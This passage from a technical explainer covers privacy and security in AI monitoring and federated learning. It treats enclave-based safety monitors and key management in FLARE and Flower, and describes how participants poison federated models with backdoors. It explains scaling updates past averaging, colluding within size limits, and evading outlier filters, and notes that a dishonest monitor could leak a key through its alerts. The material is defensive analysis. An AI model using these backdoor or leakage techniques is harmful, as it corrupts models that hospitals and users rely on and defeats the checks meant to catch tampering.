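In both systems, software chosen by the provider must decrypt the content, wherever it is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects mainly to this, and adds that neither company had disclosed its exact criteria for unsafe use or published an independent audit. The article appeared after the August previews but before Anthropic's public beta.

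When Anthropic's plan first leaked, Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that requiring customers to keep a copy is different from keeping none. Under the older form of zero retention, an intruder who broke into a customer's cloud account would have found no stored prompts unless the customer had chosen to keep them. Now the intruder may find weeks of prompts, and a court could order the customer to hand them over.

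According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even when a customer has a zero-retention arrangement. The document also calls the new system a form of zero retention but doesn't make clear whether this exception applies to it. Any bank signing up should have its contract specify whether it does.

Customers could place some of the remaining trust in enclaves. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure. If the monitor ran in an enclave, customers could check that it can send out only alerts.

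A narrow alert limits what even a dishonest monitor could leak. With 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert has 100 possible values and carries less than 7 bits, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 20 alerts, a pattern auditors could look for. The detection rules could remain secret if they were loaded into the enclave as encrypted data, as model weights are. Tetali acknowledges that appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult, and an enclave doesn't make a wrong alert easier to recognise.

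### A poisoned update behind a mask

In federated learning, the abuser is a participant who wants to damage the model or plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular input). They can train on false data or make up an update. Chandran and colleagues stress that secure aggregation prevents neither, and it makes both harder to detect.

In the earlier example, three participants had updates of 5, 8 and 2, and the aggregator learned the sum, 15. If participant 2 submits 80 instead of 8, the sum is 87. The aggregator may suspect that something is wrong but can't tell which participant is responsible. When the aggregator averages updates from 100 participants, an attacker can multiply their update by 100 to cancel the division and move the model as far as they like. The usual remedy is to limit the size of each update, which is easy when the aggregator can read it.

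A participant can prove that a hidden number is within a limit by first committing to it. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. A common form is

C = g^x h^r (mod p),

where *x* is the number, *r* is random, and *g*, *h* and *p* are public. In a toy version with g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23, a participant with x = 5 and r = 4 publishes C = 16. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers.

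To show that *x* is between 0 and 7, the participant writes it in binary, 5 = 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 4, and commits to each binary digit. With the random numbers 1, 3 and 2, these commitments are 6, 4 and 18. The aggregator checks that

6 × 4² × 18⁴ = 16 (mod 23),

which shows that the three hidden digits make up the hidden number. A cheat could find false values that fit when the numbers are this small, so real systems use numbers of about 256 bits.

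The participant must also show that each hidden digit is 0 or 1, without revealing which. If the digit is 0, then C = h^r, and if it is 1, then C/g = h^r. The participant needs to prove that it knows *r* for one of these equations. To prove it for the equation C = h^r, it picks a random *k* and sends h^k. The aggregator replies with a random challenge *e*, and the participant answers z = k + er. The aggregator checks that

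h^z = h^k · C^e.

The answer doesn't reveal *r*, because *k* hides it. Someone who doesn't know *r* can fake an answer only if they know the challenge in advance. The participant therefore runs the proof for both equations, with two challenges that must add up to the aggregator's. It can choose one challenge in advance and fake that half, but must answer the other honestly. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

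The participant could still commit to 5 and mask 80. To prevent this, participants also send their random numbers *r* through secure aggregation. The aggregator learns the totals of the updates and of the random numbers, and checks both against the product of all the commitments. In this simple design, a failed check doesn't identify who cheated, so one participant can make every round fail. Protocols that also prove each mask correct can identify the cheater, but they need more computation.

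### The price of the proof

An update of a million 16-bit numbers takes up 2 MB. At 32 bytes each, commitments to the numbers add 32 MB, and commitments to each of their 16 million binary digits would add another 512 MB. Compact proofs reduce that 512 MB to a few kilobytes, but the participant still has to compute the proof. At 100 microseconds per digit on one processor core, this would take about 27 minutes. A hospital's server could manage that, but a phone would probably leave the round before finishing.

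Checking random combinations of entries takes much less computation. For an update (3, 4), whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, adding the entries gives 7 and subtracting them gives −1. The squares of these totals, 49 and 1, average 25, which is the square of the length. For an update with any number of entries, the squared totals averaged over all choices of signs equal the squared length. The aggregator can therefore pick 1,000 random sets of signs after the participant has committed to the update, and ask for proofs about those 1,000 totals instead of a million entries. The estimated squared length has a typical error of up to about 4.5%, so the limit needs some margin. The participant must still send the 32 MB of commitments unless the protocol uses a more compact kind.

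### Attacks that stay within the limit

The limit has to apply to the length of the whole update. If it only caps each entry at 0.01, an attacker can send a million-entry update of length 10 when an honest one might have length 1.

Even a correct limit restricts only how far an attacker can push the model in each round. Suppose an attacker controls five of 100 participants and every update has a maximum length of 1. The five can move the average by up to 0.05 per round, or by up to 10 over 200 rounds. Honest participants' updates tend to correct damage to the model's ordinary performance, but they do much less against a backdoor that makes a keyboard suggest a certain company after an unusual phrase, because few honest participants ever type that phrase. A participant that trains normally on falsified data may not come near the limit.

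Differential privacy also limits what a small number of attackers can do. If the guarantee covers a participant's whole contribution and ε is 0.5, one attacker can raise the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65, plus δ. For example, if a backdoor had a 1% chance of appearing by accident, one attacker could raise that to at most about 1.65%. With ten attackers, the factor grows to e⁵, or about 148, which makes the guarantee useless. The guarantee also holds only if every participant respects the size limit, so masked updates would still need the proof.

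### Comparing updates that nobody can read

A filter can catch more by comparing updates with one another. FLiPD, by Chandran and colleagues, does this with two aggregators that must not pool their data. A participant sends a random seed to one aggregator, then combines its update with the expanded seed and sends the result to the other. This takes essentially no more data than sending the update in plaintext.

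The aggregators then measure the distance between each pair of updates, which is the number of binary digits that differ. The distance between 0110 and 0011 is 2. They add up each participant's distances to all the others and exclude anyone whose total is more than two standard deviations from the mean. They do all this on the split data, so neither aggregator sees any update or learns which ones were excluded. This removes the attacker's update from the sum, but the operator can't identify the attacker to ban them from the next round.

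The rule is weak against attackers who work together. Fewer than a fifth of the numbers in any list can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, and the same applies below it. Attackers who submit identical updates have identical totals, so the rule can't exclude them if they make up a fifth or more of the participants. With five participants, as in the BloodCounts! consortium, it can never exclude anyone. The rule is more promising for large groups with few attackers, although it may also remove an honest hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's.

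FLiPD reached 90% accuracy on MNIST, compared with about 98% for Costa and colleagues in a different set-up without a filter or added noise.

### Filtering inside an enclave

An enclave that decrypts the updates can enforce an exact size limit with simple arithmetic. It can also compare updates in any way its program allows, and test whether each one makes the model worse on a trusted set of examples. None of these checks requires commitments or a second aggregator.

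In Google's new Gboard system, phones send their training examples and the approved program computes the updates, so someone who controls a phone can submit false text but not an invented update. The enclave in SCALE-FL has access only to the total, so it can't filter individual updates.

A compromised enclave exposes everything it processes. Publishing its program also shows attackers which filters they have to get past, unless the operator supplies the thresholds privately. Even then, attackers can try different updates and watch how the model changes. For a handful of hospitals that know one another, a limit on update size and the threat of expulsion may be enough. A service with millions of anonymous phones has a much stronger reason to use filters that inspect the data.

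### The missing measurements

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement gives a detection rate, so the arguments that operators need to read prompts and that automated monitoring can replace human readers both rest on plausible examples. An independent tester could settle much of this disagreement by mixing staged attacks, some spread over weeks and several accounts, into ordinary traffic with the customers' consent. The tester would compare filters that check one request at a time, automated monitoring that reports only a category and severity, and the same monitoring followed by human review. All three should have the same false-alarm rate, and the results should show how long each took to detect an attack.

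A similar test for federated learning would run the same attacks against a proven size limit, a filter on split data and a filter inside an enclave. The attackers would have to know the defence and adapt to it, because stopping an old attack is little evidence that a filter would stop a new one. The test should count how often the backdoor survives and how many honest participants each filter excludes.

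Counting the attacks that human readers catch but the automated monitor misses would let customers know how much safety they give up for confidentiality. If there were hardly any, operators would lose their best reason for holding the keys.

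## Enrolling participants, replacing keys and recovering from loss

Participants who hold their own keys must also issue, replace and recover them. An AI company has specialists for this, whereas a hospital may have one administrator with many other duties. The manuals for NVIDIA FLARE and Flower, two open-source federated learning frameworks, show what ten hospitals would have to do to train a model together and where a key could be lost or misdirected.

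### Who vouches for the members

In FLARE, the Project Admin acts as the certificate authority, creating a root key pair and signing every member's certificate with the private key. No outside authority vouches for this root. *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements*, in the manual for OpenFL, another framework, warns that trust in such a root depends on how well the project guards its private key and distributes the root certificate. Anyone who copies that private key can issue a certificate in any hospital's name.

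DSF, a framework for sharing medical data between organisations, relies on outside certificate authorities instead, so no hospital has to guard a root key. Its *Default Root Certificates* calls for certificates that identify the organisation as well as its web address. But the authority can confirm only that an applicant is a real organisation, so the hospitals still need their own list of members.

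Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* explains that the server can keep a list of approved sites' public keys, and that a site proves its identity by signing the current time with its private key. An eavesdropper can't reuse an old signature because the time would be wrong. By default, the server checks signatures but lets any site join. It enforces the list only if the administrator starts it with a particular option.

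The Project Admin should not work for the company that runs the aggregator, because that company could then certify false keys of its own.

### Getting a key to a hospital

FLARE's original method generates all the keys in one place. The Project Admin runs a program that creates a key pair for the server, each hospital and each user, then packs each private key into a start-up kit with the owner's certificate and the root certificate. NVIDIA suggests sending the kits by SFTP or email, or letting members download them from a website called the Dashboard. Copies of a private key may therefore remain on the Project Admin's computer, on a mail server and in a hospital's downloads folder. Each kit is signed with the root key, so members can detect whether someone has altered it, but they can't tell from the signature whether someone has copied it.

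Version 2.8.0 added a method in which private keys never travel between organisations. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* sets out the steps:

1. The hospital's administrator generates a key pair on the hospital's own machine and creates a request containing the public key and the hospital's name.
2. The administrator sends the request to the Project Admin and keeps the private key.
3. The Project Admin approves the request and returns a signed certificate, the root certificate and the aggregator's address.
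4. The Project Admin gives the hospital the root certificate's fingerprint through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
5. The hospital's software compares that fingerprint with the root certificate it received, then assembles the start-up kit.

Without the separate channel, someone who controlled the email could sign the request with their own root key and supply the address of their own server. All the signatures would match, and the hospital would send its updates to the attacker. FLARE builds the kit without comparing fingerprints unless the administrator requests the check.

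An attacker could also replace the hospital's request on its way to the Project Admin and obtain a genuine certificate in the hospital's name. In OpenFL's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)*, the person who signs the certificate phones the applicant to compare a hash of the request. FLARE's instructions require a separate channel only for the root fingerprint, so the hospitals would be safer if they checked both the fingerprint and the request hash on the same call.

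FLARE's users need certificates too, and each certificate includes the user's role. With one server, ten hospitals and three users at each hospital, the Project Admin has to manage 41 certificates. A researcher whose role changes needs a new certificate, and the old one may remain valid for years.

### Keys for encrypted updates

These certificates protect the connections, but the aggregator can still read the updates. FLARE can also encrypt the updates with CKKS. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.lighter.impl.he* (2021) generates a single secret key and writes a copy into every hospital's kit, but not into the server's. Any hospital that colluded with the aggregator could expose all the others' updates. NVIDIA's *nvflare.lighter.impl.he module*, in the current manual, still describes writing the encryption keys into participants' folders.

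Whoever runs the provisioning program could also keep a copy of the secret key. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* describes an earlier product in which a third party ran the program and distributed the certificates to the hospitals. This keeps the key away from the aggregator but adds an eleventh organisation that could have it.

The newer enrolment method doesn't directly support FLARE's built-in homomorphic encryption, because the encryption needs matching settings in every kit and each hospital now builds its own kit. The hospitals must therefore choose between this encryption and private keys that never leave their machines. A threshold key would avoid the choice, but Largillier and colleagues found no built-in threshold encryption in the frameworks Flower, FATE and PySyft, so the hospitals would probably have to adapt research software to use one.

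Adding homomorphic encryption to Flower doesn't guarantee safe key custody either. In mohammad's demonstration app, *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption and Flower*, the server decrypts the total, so it could also decrypt each update. IBM's *Applying homomorphic encryption for security and privacy* describes a safer routine, in which the software generates new homomorphic keys for every experiment and gives them only to the participants.

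For masking, each pair of hospitals needs a shared secret, which makes 45 pairs. Inria's *Implement Secure Aggregation* describes how declearn, a French framework, sets these up with a protocol called X3DH. Hospital A has a long-lived identity key I_A and a fresh key E_A. Hospital B has an identity key I_B and a medium-term key S_B. In the basic version they compute

K = H(DH(I_A, S_B) ‖ DH(E_A, I_B) ‖ DH(E_A, S_B)),

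where H is a hash function and DH(X, Y) is the Diffie-Hellman secret that the owner of either key can compute. To impersonate A or B, an aggregator would need that hospital's private identity key. Someone who steals both identity keys a year later still can't compute K if the hospitals have deleted the private halves of E_A and S_B.

Declearn assumes that the hospitals have already exchanged their identity keys. Ten hospitals could do this on one video call, with each reading out its key's fingerprint.

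### One key with two jobs

FLARE's server uses its private key to prove its identity and to sign the login tokens that hospitals attach to their messages. A thief with this key could pose as the server and issue tokens in any hospital's name. To connect to the real server, the thief would still need a hospital's certificate if the server uses mutual TLS, but not if it uses ordinary TLS.

NVIDIA's security overview lists mutual TLS as the default, but its *Cert Command* page lists ordinary TLS for the newer enrolment method, so the hospitals should choose mutual TLS explicitly. Using one server key for both the certificate and the tokens is a theoretical weakness rather than a documented cause of theft. Separate keys would remove the weakness. Until FLARE offers them, a suspected leak means replacing the server's certificate and cancelling every token.

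### How many hospitals must answer

If the hospitals use a threshold key, they have to decide how many must cooperate to decrypt. Suppose each is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least *t* of the ten are reachable is

P = Σ C(10, k) · 0.95^k · 0.05^(10−k), for k from *t* to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k hospitals from ten.

| Hospitals needed | Rounds that succeed | Failures per 1,000 rounds | Colluders who can decrypt | Lost shares that make decryption impossible |
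|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 401 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 | 91.4% | 86 | 9 | 2 |
| 8 | 98.8% | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 99.99% | Fewer than 1 | 6 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from ten to seven almost eliminates failed rounds, but seven colluding hospitals can then decrypt any update whose ciphertext they obtain. Lowering it further to six barely improves availability and makes collusion easier.

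The hospitals could also keep the threshold at ten and retry after a failure. If outages are short enough for the attempts to be independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed. That may be acceptable for a model that trains overnight. Retrying doesn't help if one hospital's server is down for a week, or if a hospital permanently loses its share.

Outages and break-ins often aren't independent. If a single fault takes out four or more hospitals in 1% of rounds, a threshold of seven will lead to at least ten failures per 1,000 rounds instead of one. If one company manages the computers of four hospitals, an intruder there has four shares and needs only three more. A threshold of seven or eight seems reasonable if the hospitals have separate staff and systems. Otherwise, the hospitals should work out how many independent parties they have before choosing a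 threshold.

### When certificates expire

A certificate's expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but it can also stop a working federation. In *Secure Content from server pod of nvflare==2.1.2*, Writam18 reported that a FLARE installation began to fail after running for more than a year. The error message listed a settings file as "not secure content". A maintainer first explained that this warning appears when someone has edited the file.

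Another maintainer then pointed out that FLARE's certificates expire after 360 days and guessed that the root certificate had expired, which would have left the server unable to verify the chain of signatures. The failure is documented, but this explanation for it is unconfirmed. The suggested fix was to generate new start-up kits for every participant.

If all ten hospitals receive their kits on the same day, their certificates will all expire together. Renewing the certificates of one or two hospitals a month would avoid this and let the Project Admin catch mistakes before they affect everyone. The root certificate needs its own reminder.

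With the newer enrolment method, the root lasts 3,650 days by default and members' certificates last 1,095. A member's certificate issued after day 2,555 would therefore have a later expiry date than the root, but would normally stop working when the root expires. Replacing the root is more work than renewing a member's certificate, because FLARE does not allow kits from different roots in one deployment, so every hospital has to enrol again.

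### Lost keys and dangerous backups

Whether to back up a key depends on what its loss would destroy.

| Lost key | Consequence | Sensible backup |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's identity key | The hospital generates a new key and enrols again | None |
| The project's root key | Nobody can approve or renew members under that root | An encrypted offline copy that takes two people to open |
| The shared CKKS key, at one hospital | The hospital needs another copy | None, because the other hospitals have copies |
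| One share of a threshold key | Decryption continues if enough shares remain | Usually none, if the members can issue new shares |
| The only key to a hospital's stored records | The records are unreadable | A tested copy in a separate place |

Flower handles identity keys the same way. The administrator permanently unregisters the lost key and registers a new one. This takes a few minutes and leaves no backup that could be stolen.

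The root key is harder to protect. NVIDIA's *Dashboard Command* recommends encrypting it with a passphrase, which the administrator must enter every time the Dashboard restarts. If the only person who knows the passphrase leaves, the hospitals may have to start again with a new root. Encrypting the key also achieves very little if that person stores the passphrase next to the backup.

Replacing a root can also leave behind a forgotten backup of the old private key. When the Project Admin forces FLARE to create a new root in the same folder, the software first backs up the old files. If these include the private key, anyone who finds the backup can issue certificates that machines still trusting the old root will accept. Nobody has reported such an attack on FLARE, but the Project Admin should still destroy every copy of the old private key once the last hospital has switched to the new root.

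Backing up threshold shares requires particular care. If seven hospitals back up their shares with the same cloud company, an administrator there may be able to collect enough of them to decrypt, even though no hospital has done anything obviously wrong.

### Keys in images, logs and code

NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes a new command that prepares start-up kits for Docker and Kubernetes, which run programs from packaged images. If an engineer builds a private key into an image, anyone who can download the image can copy the key. Deleting the key in a later layer doesn't remove it from the earlier one. The hospital should leave the key out of the image and supply it only when the program starts.

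The same release sends logs from the hospitals to the server while training runs. This helps engineers find faults quickly, but if a badly written program prints a key or a patient's name, that information leaves the hospital in the log. The Dashboard also accepts the administrator's password and the root key's passphrase as part of a typed command, and many systems save such commands in a history file. The manuals don't report that either kind of leak has happened.

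Flower's sample script creates the private keys for all the sites in one folder, which Flower instructs the developer to copy into the app's directory. Flower recommends the script only for prototypes. If a developer later published the directory or sent it to all ten hospitals, anyone with a copy would have every site's private key.

The scanner GitGuardian flagged a possible secret in public code, labelled "Generic High Entropy Secret", in *Add: Homomorphic Encryption FL using TenSEAL*, a proposed addition to a federated learning project on GitHub. Scanners sometimes mistake harmless random text for a key, and nothing shows that the flagged text was in use. If a real key gets into a repository, the owner has to replace it, because deleting the file leaves the key in earlier versions.

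Audit logs help hospitals find out what a thief did with a leaked key. According to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), Flower offers audit logging only as an enterprise feature, so hospitals that use the free version would have to keep their own logs.

### Flaws in the software that issues keys

In April 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a critical flaw in all versions of the Dashboard before 2.7.2. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. An attacker could bypass the Dashboard's access checks without logging in, and might then read or alter data or run code.

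This flaw is especially serious because the Dashboard generates the start-up kits that members download, including their private keys, and works with the root key. An attacker who obtained the private keys or the root key could impersonate hospitals even after the administrator installed the update. The vulnerability record doesn't establish that the flaw exposes these keys, and the American agency CISA listed no known exploitation the day after publication. But a federation that had an old Dashboard on the open internet should consider replacing its root and all its kits as well as updating. The newer enrolment method limits the damage from such a flaw because it works without giving the hospitals' private keys to a central website.

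The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24186* describes another flaw in the same versions. A malicious message in FOBS, FLARE's own message format, might have run code, although FLARE uses FOBS because the usual Python format can run code hidden in a message. On a hospital's machine, such code might be able to read the private key, wherever the hospital had generated it.

### When a hospital leaves

If the tenth hospital leaves after two years, the other nine must stop accepting its identity. This is simple in Flower because one server keeps the list of accepted identities. FLARE's certificate command can create a root and request or approve a certificate, but it cannot revoke one. The Project Admin can remove the hospital from its studies, but the hospital's certificate may remain valid for another year. To make that certificate useless, the other nine would have to enrol under a new root.

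Other systems distribute a revocation list to every machine. HCL's *Revoking Client Certificates*, from the manual of a product for managing computers, describes how the product's relays collect an updated list after each revocation. A relay that misses the update would presumably continue to accept the computer whose certificate was revoked. Fortinet's web firewall has the opposite risk, because it blocks clients' traffic when its list expires, so a failed update can lock out legitimate clients. Neither product is made for federated learning, but hospitals that used revocation lists would also have to choose whether to keep relying on an old list.

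With masking, each hospital also has to remove the departed member's identity key. If hospital 4 was offline and still has the old list, a malicious aggregator could include hospital 10 in hospital 4's next round as an accomplice. To prevent this, the hospitals can number each version of the member list, have every member sign it, and refuse to start a round unless everyone has the same version.

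If the ten hospitals shared a CKKS decryption key, hospital 10 still has its copy after its identity is blocked. The others must generate a new key before the next round, but this doesn't protect old ciphertexts that hospital 10 or the aggregator kept. The aggregator should delete individual updates after each round, although the hospitals can't verify that it has. IBM's use of new keys for each experiment limits how many updates one old key can expose.

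The remaining members of a threshold key group can replace their shares without changing the key. In the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, the secret was 42, any two of three people could recover it, and their shares were 65, 88 and 10, modulo 101. When person 3 leaves, the other two create a random line that passes through zero. If its slope is 5, they add 5 and 10 to their shares and get 70 and 98, which still give 2 × 70 − 98 = 42. Each can contribute part of the random slope, so neither has to reveal a share or learn the secret.

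Person 3's old share no longer works with the new shares. Combining it with person 1's new share gives 100 instead of 42. But if person 1 has kept the old share of 65, perhaps in a forgotten backup, combining it with person 3's 10 still gives 42. The protection therefore depends on the remaining members deleting their old shares.

The departure also lowers the share of rounds that succeed from 99.9% to 99.2%, because seven of the nine remaining hospitals must now take part. The hospitals could restore the 99.9% rate by generating a new key with a threshold of six, but six colluding hospitals could then decrypt.

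### How ten drug companies divided custody

MELLODDY, a European project in which ten competing pharmaceutical companies trained models for drug discovery, faced many of these problems. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes its platform, which was spread across several Amazon Web Services accounts, with the computing clusters on private networks. The partners combined their gradients cryptographically after each round of training.

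According to VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*, each drug company in the project registered its data in its own local instance of the platform. Owkin supplied the federated learning software, Kubermatic provided the infrastructure for each company, and the Substra Foundation ran the technical operations and monitored the workloads. A private blockchain recorded activity so that the partners could trace it. An outside firm and each drug company's own IT staff audited the platform.

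Separate instances make it harder for one company's administrator to reach another's data, and the audits let each company examine software it hadn't written. But the ten companies weren't fully independent, because they relied on the same cloud host for part of the platform and a serious flaw in Owkin's software could have affected all of them at once.

MELLODDY also reduced what the keys had to protect. The companies shared only the first layers of the model, and each kept its own final layers. MELLODDY explains that gradients near the output contain more information about a compound's biological activity. A company that left could keep the shared layers it had already received but would not have its competitors' final layers.
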